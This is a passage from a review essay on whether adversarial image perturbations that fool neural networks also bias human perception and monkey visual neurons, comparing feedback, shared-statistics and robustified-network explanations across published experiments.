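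Mohsenzadeh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. The brain's signals began to distinguish individual pictures at 28 milliseconds when each picture appeared alone, but at 64 or 70 milliseconds in the rapid runs. They argue that a purely feedforward signal should start at the same time in each case. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a faint signal takes longer to stand out from the noise even if it starts at the same time, and because 28 milliseconds is sooner than V1 normally responds to anything.

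In defence of masking, *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) argues that masks disrupt feedforward processing only at much shorter delays than those in its experiments. Later results from Tang and colleagues fit this, since whole objects became harder to recognise only when the mask followed almost immediately. A critic could still answer that whole objects are so easy to recognise that half the usual evidence is enough.

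Xie and colleagues accept that the masking assumption is open to doubt, and they consider whether an early mask just makes the signal noisier. Their classifier could still identify the photographs well when they trained and tested it on early-mask trials. It did badly when they mixed early and late masks, which suggests that the activity had changed in kind. This answers the concern about noise well, but it doesn't quite settle whether the masking assumption is right, because signals from the mask reach the same neurons and could alter their firing pattern without any feedback.

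More persuasive evidence comes from experiments that interfere with the brain directly. Wyatte and colleagues describe one in which magnetic pulses to V1 and V2 made people worse at judging whether a picture contained an animal. The pulses had this effect when they came 90 to 210 milliseconds after the picture, well after the first signals had passed through. They may have disrupted late feedforward signals from the fainter parts of the picture rather than feedback, though Wyatte and colleagues think those parts matter little when a picture is clear.

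Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo temporarily switched off part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in monkeys. Neuroscience News' *Neural Pathway Crucial to Successful Rapid Object Recognition in Primates* reports that the animals became worse at recognising objects, especially in pictures whose objects normally become identifiable late in IT activity. Those objects also became harder to identify from IT activity. The prefrontal cortex comes after IT in visual processing, so this result, which doesn't depend on masks, is difficult to explain without feedback.

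Feedback therefore does seem to help with difficult pictures, but it is less clear whether a mask can isolate the first pass, because its timing involves a trade-off. The early mask that Xie and colleagues used came 34 milliseconds after the picture appeared, soon enough that it might have cut into the feedforward signal. The later mask in the 2018 experiment interfered less with the first pass but let some feedback through. Some later work overlooks this problem. Kar and colleagues, for example, cite the 2018 experiment as support for the claim that masks limit vision to the first feedforward response, but that experiment assumed this and did not test it.

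The view can still hold if a brief, masked look only reduces feedback in the brain. It would then predict that adversarial images lose some of their effect as people get more time. But reduced feedback alone wouldn't show that the error occurs in the first pass.

### From hidden objects to adversarial ones

None of the studies of masking and feedback described here used adversarial images. Their pictures had missing parts, obstacles, clutter or scrambled detail, or were simply shown very briefly. Elsayed and colleagues did use adversarial images, but they masked every trial and did not record brain activity, so they could not observe a first impression forming and then changing.

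Researchers could test this with existing recording methods, like those of Kar and colleagues, by showing a monkey an image of a cat perturbed towards "dog" and reading the activity in IT every 10 milliseconds. If the view is right, the activity should first look like the response to a dog, then some tens of milliseconds later like the response to a cat. If it looks like the response to a cat from the start, there is no mistake for feedback to correct. The existing results for challenge images don't settle this, because they show when the right answer emerged but not whether a particular wrong answer came first.

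There is also reason to doubt that adversarial images would behave like hidden objects. Hiding part of an object removes information, whereas an adversarial perturbation adds information that points to the wrong answer. Wyatte and colleagues explain how feedback could help with missing information. If a viewer can see only the wheels of a bicycle, the neurons that respond to wheels send signals back to earlier areas. Those signals activate neurons for the features that usually go with wheels, such as handlebars and a saddle, until the brain responds as if the whole bicycle were in view. If the first pass had picked up traces of a dog in a picture of a cat, the same process could do harm by filling in the rest of the dog.

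The model that Tang and colleagues built makes the problem concrete. They took the 4,096 values in AlexNet's second-to-last layer and connected them to one another, so that the layer could update itself repeatedly:

$$h_t = \mathrm{satlins}(W h_{t-1})$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of values after $t$ updates, and $W$ holds the strengths of the connections. The function satlins limits each value to the range from −1 to 1. The researchers set $W$ so that the pattern for each whole object stayed the same from one update to the next. A partial object gives the layer an incomplete pattern, and the updates pull it towards one of the whole-object patterns. The updates raised the model's accuracy on partial objects to 57 per cent, significantly better than AlexNet alone. Feeding in a mask after only two updates lowered accuracy to 37 per cent.

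A network of this kind settles on a stored pattern near its starting point, which helps if the first pass has produced a weak version of the right answer. But if a perturbation has already pushed the starting point closer to the pattern for "dog", the network will tend to settle on "dog". This view therefore needs feedback that can overturn a first impression as well as fill in missing parts, for instance by checking that impression against details of the picture that don't fit.

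Kar and colleagues also found that networks with more than 20 layers, from the Inception and ResNet families, predicted the late responses in IT better than AlexNet and other eight-layer networks did. They suggest that feedback in the brain may do roughly what extra layers do in a network, by adding steps of processing. But the ten networks that Elsayed and colleagues attacked came from the same two families, and all of them were fooled. If feedback gives the brain only what extra layers give a network, it could help people recognise a half-hidden bicycle without protecting them from adversarial images.

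## The view that people and networks pick up the same faint image statistics

Veerabadran and colleagues, whose team includes many of the researchers behind the 2018 experiment, argue that a perturbed picture carries a strong signal from the object in the photograph and a faint one from the perturbation. In their account, people and networks register both signals, but the faint one can decide a network's answer, while people rely almost entirely on the strong one. The feedback view holds that a perturbation briefly fools the brain and later signals correct the mistake, but on this account there may be no mistake to correct.

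On this account, brief, masked exposure makes the faint signal easier to measure by weakening the strong one, but it doesn't create the effect. The view therefore predicts that perturbations will bias people even with unlimited time, as long as the object itself doesn't make the answer clear.

### Two versions of one photograph

Experiments 2 to 4 test that prediction. On each trial, a participant saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions stayed on screen, without a mask, until the participant chose one. Since both showed the same object, people unaffected by the perturbations would pick each version half the time.

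About 100 people took part online for each class or pair of classes. Each completed 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer, such as unaltered images of a dog and a cat side by side. Anyone who failed one of these (or two, in Experiment 4) had to stop, and the researchers discarded their data. The researchers asked participants to use their own judgement and said they would compare the answers with a machine's.

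The researchers attacked six networks at once, with perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, all well below the 32 used in the 2018 experiment. Because people at home look at different screens from different distances and angles, the software randomly rotated, resized and shifted the picture during the attack to favour perturbations that survive such changes.

| Experiment | The two versions | People | Bias, in points above 50% (95% confidence interval) | Remaining worry |
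|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat, made more cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | 389 | 3 to 5 | One version may just be sharper |
| 3 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 | One version may look more distorted |
| 4 | Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same photograph perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 | The question is odd |

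These figures pool the four budgets, and the bias grew with the budget. Each experiment used four classes or pairs of classes, and the bias was reliably above chance for all twelve.

In Experiment 2, a perturbation could make a cat look more like a cat simply by sharpening it. The mirrored perturbation in Experiment 3 is a control, like the upside-down one from 2018, but it is stricter because the left and right sides of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. In a separate test, people still saw more distortion in the properly aligned version, but Veerabadran and colleagues report that distortion did not drive the choices.

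Experiment 4 addresses both concerns. In alternate blocks, people picked either the more cat-like or the more truck-like version from the same kind of pair. Someone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted version would pick the same one for both questions, so the bias would cancel out. But people's choices changed with the question.

The researchers also looked for simpler explanations. They found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect in Experiment 4, or that people responded more to conspicuous perturbations, such as texture on a plain sky. People made few errors when naming single pictures, even at a budget of 16, so the perturbations had not turned one object into another.

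### How small the effect is

At a budget of 2, people in Experiment 4 chose the version that the attack favoured on 52 per cent of trials. A network not used in the attack did so on 85.3 per cent. If both followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, people followed it on about 4 per cent of trials and the network on about 71 per cent. Inattention must explain some of this gap, but surely not most of it.

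With 389 people, a two-point shift is still unlikely to be luck (p = 0.002). It's harder to tell whether nearly everyone leans very slightly or a minority leans rather more. If the trials were split evenly between budgets, each person made only 24 choices at this one, and guessing alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The reported effect size (Cohen's *d* of 0.18) implies a standard deviation of roughly 11, only slightly more than guessing would produce.

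The networks also predict poorly which pictures will sway people. Across the pictures in each of the three experiments, the correlation between people's bias and that of a network not used in the attack was 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18. The network therefore accounts for 2 to 8 per cent of the variation in people's bias, although noise in the human averages will have lowered these figures.

### Does the vase look like a cat?

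In Experiment 4, people had to say which of two pictures of omelettes looked more like a cat. Noticing that a picture had been altered wouldn't tell them whether it had been altered towards a cat or a truck. This answers the simplest form of the objection that the experiment shows only that people can find a trace when told to look for one.

The pairs of classes were sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, and elephant and clock, so every pair contained an animal and a manufactured object. A viewer who noticed only that one version had more fur-like marks and the other more straight lines could do better than chance on all four. People evidently get some information about the target from the perturbation, though perhaps no more than whether it is an animal. The false condition in the 2018 experiment did separate cats from dogs and spiders from snakes, but with much larger perturbations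 and a brief exposure.

People may also use a trace without seeing the picture differently. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) acknowledge that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, but argue that people often act on perceptual signals too weak for them to feel confident about or even notice. In their example, a viewer sees a vase of flowers, but some brain activity suggests that "there's a hint of cat about it".

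The reply is partly convincing. If the choices felt arbitrary, most people were probably not reasoning that curved marks go with sheep and straight ones with chairs. But this is stronger evidence that people are sensitive to the perturbation than that they see a hint of a cat in it. The signal that tips a guess between "cat" and "truck" could be a fragment of texture that the brain connects with cats only when the question is asked. A better test would avoid asking about cats. Experimenters could show a perturbed image of a vase and then measure whether viewers recognise a faint picture of a cat any sooner.

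### Why the researchers credit images and not architecture

People might share errors with these networks because the networks are built a little like the visual cortex. Convolutional networks, the usual kind, apply the same small filters across a picture and combine the results over many layers, a design inspired by the visual system. Self-attention networks, which come from language processing, cut a picture into patches and combine information from all of them, however far apart they are, which is unlike anything in the early visual areas.

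Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same photographs, to almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3 and 86.6 per cent). They then repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each. People made the predicted choice on 51.5 per cent of trials with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5 per cent with the self-attention ones. Both results were above chance, and they did not differ significantly (p = 0.062).

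Experiment 5 compared the two kinds of network directly. The 396 participants saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed by each kind of network towards the same class at a budget of 16, and chose the version more like that class. They favoured the self-attention version, with a confidence interval of 10 to 13 percentage points for the preference.

To find out why, the researchers smoothed away the finer noise in each perturbation and counted the remaining edges. The self-attention perturbations had more edges, which often followed the contours of the photographed object. People tended to prefer the version with more edges, but only weakly (the correlation was 0.16). In a separate test, the self-attention networks relied somewhat more on shape, as people do, than the convolutional networks did.

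Experiment 4 is convincing because its question could be reversed. That was impossible in Experiment 5, where both versions pointed to the same class. A viewer who preferred clearer lines would have produced the same result whatever the lines depicted. The researchers checked that brightness and contrast did not differ between the versions, but the edges, which viewers can see, did differ.

The researchers base their conclusion more on the fact that both kinds of network can predict human choices at all. If the less brain-like design works at least as well, resemblance to the brain's wiring can't be the main reason. They credit higher-order image statistics, which are regularities involving many pixels at once, beyond simple properties such as average brightness. This argument by elimination leaves other explanations open, because both networks also lack feedback and both learned to attach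 the same labels to the same photographs. The researchers also didn't isolate a particular statistic and show that people respond to it.

### Fragile patterns that predict the right answer

More direct evidence that perturbations contain real regularities comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

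$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\;\geq\;\rho\;>\;0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\geq\;\gamma\;>\;0$$

A non-robust feature helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a small perturbation can reverse it. Standard training rewards any feature that helps with classification, so networks learn both robust and non-robust features.

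To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After doing this for every photograph in the set, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on clean, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

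| How the researchers chose the new labels | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on clean pictures from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| At random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| By a fixed rule, so that every dog gets the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. In the last row, a fixed rule assigns the new labels, so the visible object predicts them perfectly. A network that learned only "dog shapes mean cat" would get clean photographs of dogs wrong. But the new network got many clean pictures right, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

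This view also explains why adversarial images transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network will reverse them in another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

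However, the theory does not predict that people will respond. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans and attribute adversarial images to human ideas about which changes should matter. One way to explain why people might still respond is the hypothesis in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many fragile features are small pieces of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network might give great weight to a faint whisker-like pattern that a person, taking in the whole face, barely notices. The edges in Experiment 5 fit this hypothesis but don't establish it.

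### Later tests of the shared-statistics idea

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) replicated the relabelling result on five collections of medical images with a budget of 4. On one set of tissue images, the new network scored 59 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of networks trained this way usually fell to just above chance when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in similar ways.

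Some perturbations exploit a blind spot in one particular network rather than such features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) call these "adversarial bugs" in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. To detect them, the researchers retrained the attacked network four times from different random starts and checked whether the retrained copies reacted to the perturbation. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly changed features of the data. Bugs were also easier to disrupt. Random flips, crops and small rotations restored the network's correct answer for about 86 per cent of perturbations designed not to transfer, whereas ordinary perturbations kept their effect about 95 per cent of the time.

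An attack that exploits a network's bugs would have no reason to affect people. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked six networks together and made their perturbations withstand rotation and resizing, both of which should have filtered out such bugs. An experiment that used a single network and allowed only tiny changes to the image could find no effect on people without refuting the view that people and networks pick up the same faint statistics.

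Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a harder problem for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They extracted non-robust features from ordinary classifiers and tested whether networks that learn without labels, for instance by removing noise from pictures, could use them too. On a set of small ImageNet photographs, a classifier trained with labels on these features reached 65 per cent of the accuracy it would have had with the original pictures, while a network trained to remove noise reached 14 per cent. With robust features, the two networks reached 88 and 86 per cent respectively.

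Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. If that is right, it's not obvious why people would share them, since people learn much of what they know about the visual world without labels. The test may be somewhat unfair, because the features came from classifiers trained with labels. Still, if all good visual systems were sensitive to these features, the features should have done better in the test.

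Another explanation puts the weakness in how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features have to overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the picture activates it, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

This sum, the interference from the other features, is usually small, but an attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly so that their overlaps with "dog" add up. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed this in small artificial networks, where the rate of transfer rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' patterns of overlap became more alike. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are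 Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think interference can also explain the relabelling result, because a perturbation activates mixtures of useful features.

If Stevinson and colleagues are right, a perturbation towards "dog" need not contain anything dog-like. People would then lean towards "dog" only if features overlapped in their brains in much the same way as in the network. Stevinson and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, but nobody has shown that this extends to people.

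Some evidence suggests that standard networks have little in common with one another in the faint image statistics they pick up, let alone with the brain. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, fitted many networks to brain scans so that each could predict activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. The standard networks predicted about equally well, yet an imperceptible perturbation that strongly changed one network's prediction had little effect on the others'. However, the researchers used one-step attacks on single networks, which are the least likely to transfer, and didn't test the perturbations on people.

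Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Experiments 2 to 4. The closest follow-up, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used an image generator to make handwritten digits that networks classified with high uncertainty or classified differently from one another. In 116,715 answers from 246 people, viewers also disagreed about many of the digits. However, these were new images with visibly ambiguous shapes rather than clear images with a faint addition. One standard network's uncertainty about a digit also had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed about it (0.08). Retraining the network on human answers raised the correlation to 0.74.

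### Why people might give the faint signal so little weight

If people and networks do share a sensitivity, the gap between 52 and 85 per cent still needs explaining. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that networks learn from too narrow a range of pictures, train for only one task, and don't explicitly represent depth or separate objects. They also mention the lack of feedback, so their view allows that feedback could reduce the influence of a perturbation. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, give some reason to consider other explanations first. They studied a related mismatch, over which individual pictures are hard for people and for networks, and place its origin early in processing.

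One early difference between people and networks is the range of detail they use. *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* reports that people recognise objects through a band of spatial frequencies only two octaves wide, so the finest detail they rely on is about four times as fine as the coarsest. Most networks use a much broader range. A perturbation can spread across all of it, but the part outside the human band will have little effect on people. The brain's response to visual noise is also much weaker in the later object areas than in V1, but it doesn't disappear. If perturbations behave like that noise, enough might survive to influence a forced choice without changing how anyone would label the picture.

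## The view that a network's training, not viewing time, explains the gap

Any attack on people depends on transfer, so a perturbation computed on a poor model of human vision will have little effect on them, however vulnerable they are. James DiCarlo's group at MIT thinks this is why people have seemed so hard to fool. On this view, small changes that alter what people see exist, but earlier researchers missed them because they searched with standard networks. Searching with a robustified network should reveal them, and they should work even when people have plenty of time to look.

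The group expected this because perturbations computed on robustified networks tend to look meaningful to people, unlike the speckle from standard ones, and because activity inside robustified networks is, by some measures, closer to activity in the primate visual cortex.

### Four versions of one network

Gaziv and colleagues attacked four versions of ResNet50, one standard and three trained to be robust to perturbations within L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. All four had the same design, without feedback, and differed only in their training, so training must account for any difference in how their perturbations affect people.

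The researchers recruited 119 people online to sort pictures into nine classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen instead of a mask, and viewers then had unlimited time to press a button. On some trials they had to name a plain circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to measure how often each person answered at random, and corrected the scores accordingly.

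Some perturbations pushed the network away from the right class, and others pushed it towards one of the eight wrong ones. These are the results at an L2 budget of 30:

| Source of the change | Aim | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Away from the right class | Very small |
| Network robustified at 3 | Away from the right class | About 90% of answers no longer matched the original photograph |
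| Standard network | Towards a chosen class | None |
| Network robustified at 3 or 10 | Towards a chosen class | About 60% chose that class (chance: 11%) |
| A real photograph of the chosen class, faintly mixed in | Towards a chosen class | None |

The 90 per cent figure is less informative than it sounds. Someone who guesses among nine answers is wrong 89 per cent of the time, so viewers would have scored about the same if the perturbation had made the pictures unrecognisable. Noise in general doesn't do this, and the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that random changes begin to impair recognition at an L2 norm of about 30. But a perturbation aimed at the dog in a photograph might make the dog unrecognisable without making it look like anything else.

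The targeted attacks rule this out as a general explanation. Viewers who couldn't recognise anything would have picked the class the attack targeted about one time in nine, but the actual viewers picked it six times in ten.

The starting picture made little difference. The target class received 51 per cent of answers when the researchers started from photographs of the same animals from other sources, 55 per cent with arbitrary pictures from the internet, and 70 per cent with pure noise, although the noise often produced unconvincing animals. The researchers could also target animal classes outside the original nine by pushing the network's internal response towards its average response to 60 example photographs of the new class.

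People needed perturbations about twice as large to be misled as often as the comparison network, a copy of the attacked network trained from a different random start. Robustified training had closed most of the gap. Raising the training budget from 3 to 10 didn't close the rest, because the resulting network's perturbations disrupted people's answers less for their size.

Elsayed and colleagues left open the possibility that people with time to look are vulnerable only to perturbations that networks without feedback can't find. But a network without feedback found the perturbations that affected Gaziv and colleagues' viewers. Those viewers saw the images for 200 milliseconds without a mask, which gave feedback time to act, and the effect was about the same in a follow-up with exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. If feedback corrects errors from the first pass, it did not correct these.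 Feedback might still protect people from the perturbations of standard networks. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no brief, masked condition that could have revealed a first impression.

The near-zero result for the standard network doesn't contradict Veerabadran and colleagues either. A bias as small as the one they found could easily disappear when people choose among nine names and the perturbation comes from a single network.

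### Attacking single sites in a monkey's cortex

DiCarlo's group had already looked for the same vulnerability inside the brain. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT). At each site an electrode picked up the firing of several neurons. If $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to picture $x$, the site's sensitivity at a budget of $\epsilon$ is

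$$s_i(x,\epsilon)=\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\,|\,r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\,|,\qquad \tilde{s}_i(\epsilon)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,s_i(x,\epsilon)\,]}{\sigma_i}.$$

The first expression is the largest change in response that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The second averages this change over many photographs and divides it by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered photographs. A value of 1 means the perturbation changes the response about as much as responses normally vary between photographs. This scaling allows neurons to be compared with network units.

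Finding the largest change requires a gradient, so the researchers modeled the monkey's IT with a robustified ResNet50 that had one output for each site. They computed perturbations that would raise or lower each output as much as possible. They then showed the monkey the clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, retrained the network on the responses, and used it to compute new perturbations for the next day. At a budget of 1, the perturbations changed the sites' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second.

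Adversarial images changed the responses of units near the end of a standard ResNet50 by more than ten times their normal spread. The monkey's IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than those units, and units in two networks trained to be robust were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

The estimate for the monkey is a lower bound on how fragile its neurons are. The researchers attacked the networks with full access to their weights, starting from 100 random points for each unit. For the monkey they had only the stand-in, so they surely missed some of the most effective perturbations.

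They also calculated the monkey's sensitivity conservatively. Firing rates vary from one showing to the next, so the average size of the change would be above zero even if a perturbation had no effect. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's model had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random variation then cancels out, and every wrong prediction lowers the estimate.

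The researchers also took photographs from a category that a site barely responded to, such as dogs, and perturbed them slightly until the site responded as strongly as it did to its preferred category. Across 17 sites, this took an average L2 budget of about 4. At a budget of 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories, yet the pictures usually didn't look like those categories. At a budget of 1, people telling perturbed pictures from clean ones were right 51 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

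### Fragile neurons and stable perception

Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is a paradox only if single neurons in IT represent object categories. If many neurons represent a category together, a perturbation that disrupts one of them need not change what the animal sees. For example, if a later area averaged the responses of 1,000 sites, changing one site's response by three standard deviations would shift the average by only 0.003 standard deviations, provided the others did not change.

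A system can be more or less robust than its parts. For example, robust parts can form a fragile system, because many tiny shifts in the same direction can add up. Lonnqvist and colleagues assume that the pictures didn't fool the monkey, but Guo and colleagues hadn't tested this. They had also suggested that the brain might correct errors across a population of neurons or in a later area.

The objection is sound, and it limits what the monkey recordings can show about perception. The experiment on people supplies some of the missing evidence, since it shows that their answers change at an L2 norm of 30. But that is much larger than the norms of 1 to 10 that strongly affected the monkey's neurons, and the experiment doesn't show that perturbations that small change what anyone sees.

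Later recordings from the same group clarify the distinction between neurons and perception. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues tried to change the activity of chosen IT sites in three monkeys without disturbing neighbouring sites. On the first day they recorded responses to thousands of photographs and fitted a robustified network to those responses, usually for about ten sites. Overnight they computed perturbations for new photographs, and on the second day they showed the monkey the altered photographs.

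In one test with seven sites, the researchers raised the activity of three of them, one at a time, by averages of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations. One site, which fired between 54 and 294 times a second for ordinary photographs, averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. In more general tests, where the target was a pattern across ten sites, the intended change averaged 2.7 standard deviations and was about 2.6 times as large as the side effects. The network generally predicted stronger effects than the monkeys showed.

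The altered photographs looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers, who didn't test what the monkeys perceived. The researchers suggest that many different states of IT may accompany much the same perception, which is close to what Lonnqvist and colleagues had argued. Perturbations can evidently push a population of neurons into unusual states, but a behavioural test is needed to find out whether the animal then sees something else.

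### Why standard networks are poor guides

Prince, Wang and colleagues at Harvard (2025) independently tested the claim that robustified networks are better models of vision. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, they fitted a standard and a robustified ResNet50 to recordings from face-responsive parts of IT. The two networks predicted responses to ordinary photographs about equally well. The researchers then used each network to turn ten photographs into series of 11 versions designed to raise or lower a site's firing in steps.

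Image versions made with the robustified network changed the firing roughly as planned. The average correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.86 for that network and 0.47 for the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.71 and 0.31. The robustified network's changes seemed to emphasise the contours of faces, while the standard network's emphasised textures such as hair and fur. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes similar control with an adversarially trained vision transformer, so the advantage isn't limited to ResNet50.

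Two networks can therefore respond similarly to ordinary photographs but be sensitive to different small changes. According to *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, networks that fail to control neurons tend to produce changes in very fine detail, to which the neurons respond less. People also make little use of the finest detail when they recognise objects, which may partly explain why standard perturbations barely affect them.

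McNeal and Ratan Murty studied networks fitted to human brain scans. They found that perturbations made with robustified versions of these networks, unlike those made with standard versions, transferred to other networks and changed the pictures in meaningful ways. They didn't test the perturbations on people.

### Was the viewer fooled, or did the picture change?

Gaziv and colleagues compared people's answers with the label of the original photograph, so their 90 per cent figure counts an answer as an error even if the change to the image made it correct. If someone painted a cat over a photograph of a dog, for example, the answer "cat" would count as an error. This is the hardest objection to their result, and it is also a problem for anyone who wants to measure the robustness of networks.

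Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for the label people would give picture $x$. On the broadest definition, a classifier $f$ is wrong about an altered picture $x^*$ if $f(x^*)\neq\mathcal{O}(x^*)$. Checking this requires people to label every altered picture, so researchers usually assume, as Elsayed and colleagues did, that a small change leaves the original label correct.

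A perturbation can change what a photograph shows even when its L2 norm is surprisingly small. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. When the subject of a photograph is small, replacing it doesn't require a large total change.

The two standards give opposite verdicts when unhurried viewers agree that a perturbed dog now looks like a cat:

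| Answer to the altered picture | Judged by the original label | Judged by what unhurried viewers call the altered picture |
|---|---|---|
| A person says "cat" | Wrong | Right |
| A person says "dog" | Right | Wrong |
| A network says "cat" | Fooled | Right |
| A network says "dog" | Robust | Misses a real change |

Judged by the original label, about 90 per cent of the viewers' answers were wrong. The error rate under the other standard won't be known until someone asks unhurried viewers to name the finished pictures. It would still be about 90 per cent if they all named the original animal, but low if they mostly gave the same new answers as people who saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds. The follow-up with longer exposures makes a low rate more likely, at least for exposures up to 800 milliseconds. Some pictures may no longer show any recognisable animal, in which case none of the nine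 buttons would be right.

Both standards for the correct label affect whether people count as fooled. Unhurried viewers can't be fooled as a group if their judgment decides what a picture shows, but if the original label is always right, anyone allowed to change the image enough can "fool" people by replacing the object.

Unhurried viewers may also disagree with one another. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned networks on about 200 answers from individual people, then generated handwritten digits intended to make two people give different answers. The fine-tuning made the networks better at steering people towards the intended answers. It makes little sense to ask for the one true label of a digit that two viewers reliably label differently.

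The evidence that people had been fooled would be much stronger if they reliably gave different names to two pictures they couldn't tell apart. People can't tell the pictures apart when the change has an L2 norm of 1, but the change can be plain to see at 30, the level at which the 2023 experiment reported its main results. Guo and colleagues, including two of the three researchers behind the 2023 experiment, had criticised the 2018 experiment on similar grounds. They wrote that above a budget of 20, anyone could mislead people by pasting in another object, without using a model of vision.

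Two typical photographs are about 130 apart in L2 norm, and the squared distance is proportional to the area that changes. A budget of 30 therefore allows pasting over roughly $(30/130)^2$, or 5 per cent, of a typical picture, which is a patch about 50 pixels square in a picture 224 pixels square. Gaziv and colleagues' control blended a real photograph of the chosen class into the whole picture, where it was only faintly visible. Pasting a small, clear cat into one corner would have been a tougher comparison.

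The result is still impressive. The robustified network was given no information about what people would see, yet its changes to a picture made most of them see a particular animal. A standard network with the same design and the same limit on how much it could change the picture did not achieve this. This is good evidence that training determines how well a network's sensitivities match ours, whether or not we call the viewers' answers mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that people are easy to fool.

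The twofold gap between people and the network is also easier to interpret than the 90 per cent figure. At perturbation budgets where the network has changed its answer but people still see the original animal, the network is wrong whether it is judged by the original label or by what people see.

Training can also make a network insensitive to changes that people rightly notice. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network for handwritten digits with a mathematical guarantee that its answers would stay correct on 87 per cent of test pictures, even if every pixel changed by up to 40 per cent of its range. The guarantee assumed that such changes never alter the digit. The researchers edited 50 digits by hand within this limit to look like other digits, and the network's answers matched human labels on only 12 per cent of them.

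### Perturbations that help

A perturbation towards the right answer avoids much of this difficulty, because the correct label stays the same. In *L-WISE* (2024), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, including Gaziv and DiCarlo, used a robustified ResNet50 to make photographs of animals easier to recognise. Sixty-two people saw each picture for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 animals. They were right about 75 per cent of the time with the original photographs and up to 84 per cent with the enhanced ones, at an L2 budget of 20. Ordinary tools for adjusting contrast and lighting did not significantly improve accuracy, although they altered the pictures more.

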